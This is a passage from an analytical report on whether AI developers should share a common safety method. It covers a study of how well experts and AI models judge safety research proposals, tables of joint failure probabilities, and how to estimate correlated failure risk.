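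The project also has some evidence on whether diversity lowers quality. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, scores on the target benchmarks were as good or better. In separate behavioral audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. When left alone, the agents mostly settled on one training method for each kind of misbehavior. If every developer hands its safety research to AI agents that read the same papers, developers that meant to use different methods could end up using the same one without anyone deciding on it.

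### Whether experts can pick the better method

The value of a standard depends on how well it was chosen. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well people and AI models can judge proposals for safety research. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience rated 135 AI-written proposals. Four researchers rated each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

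When researchers compared proposals for the same problem, their initial preferences agreed with those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was 68% in cases where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, but these were less than a fifth of the total.

The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, limited to confident judgments in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that experts agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others scored close to chance. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

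The researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and experts choosing an industry's safety method would surely take longer. The benchmark also measures agreement among experts, who may all be wrong, and a good research proposal isn't the same thing as a reliable method. Still, the figures are useful for seeing how much the choice matters. Suppose one method fails at a rate of 0.02 and another at 0.20, and five developers must choose without knowing which is which. The table shows the chance that at least one fails:

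| Chance of picking the better method | One choice for all five | Five independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 77% | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 53% | 0.37 | 0.42 |

Choosing together is slightly better than choosing separately at every level of skill below perfect, but skill matters much more. Raising the accuracy of a common choice from 53% to 77% lowers U by 0.14, while switching from separate choices to a common one lowers it by about 0.05.

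The result changes if each developer has a different best method. In the earlier example with two such developers, U was 0.216 when they shared a method. It falls to 0.12 if each picks its own method with 77% accuracy, and is still slightly lower, at 0.20, with 53% accuracy. So weak judgment is a good reason to pool expertise when one method is best for everyone, but a poor reason to require a common method when developers' needs differ.

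### Which numbers need judgment

Researchers can estimate ρ for ordinary errors and the quality gap for minor misbehavior, and they could do both much better with more data. The corresponding numbers for catastrophes need expert judgment:

| Quantity | Ordinary errors and minor misbehavior | Catastrophic failure |
|---|---|---|
| ρ between different models or programs | From near 0 to about 0.5 | Judgment; almost any value from 0 to 1 |
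| Increase in ρ from sharing a method | Positive but modest in code; unmeasured for safety methods | Judgment |
| Failures under the worse method, relative to the better | About 1.2 to 4 times | Judgment; the better method on benchmarks could be the worse one here |
| Failure probability | Measurable with enough tests | Judgment, with weak limits from experience |

The upper figure for ρ comes from Chen's mathematics questions in the discussion of failure patterns, where the correlation between yes-or-no errors was 0.53.

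We can infer very little about p from experience. Suppose five developers have each gone three years without a catastrophe, and their failures are independent. A yearly failure rate as high as 18% would still produce such a record one time in 20. At that rate, each developer's probability of failing within ten years is 0.86. If the developers' failures are correlated, the record is even weaker evidence, because five safe developers are then closer to one observation than to five. The record is also a limited guide to later systems, which will be more capable than the ones that produced it.

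For ρ, it is probably better to ask experts a conditional question than to ask for a correlation: if one developer fails, how likely is it that another given developer fails in the same period? If c is the answer, the earlier formula rearranges to

ρ = (c − p) / (1 − p)

If an expert puts p at 0.10 and c between 0.2 and 0.8, this implies a ρ between 0.11 and 0.78. As ρ rises across that range, U for five developers in the shared-cause model falls from 0.38 to 0.17. Uncertainty about p affects the risk even more. With ρ fixed at 0.5, U is 0.03 if p is 0.01, and 0.57 if p is 0.30.
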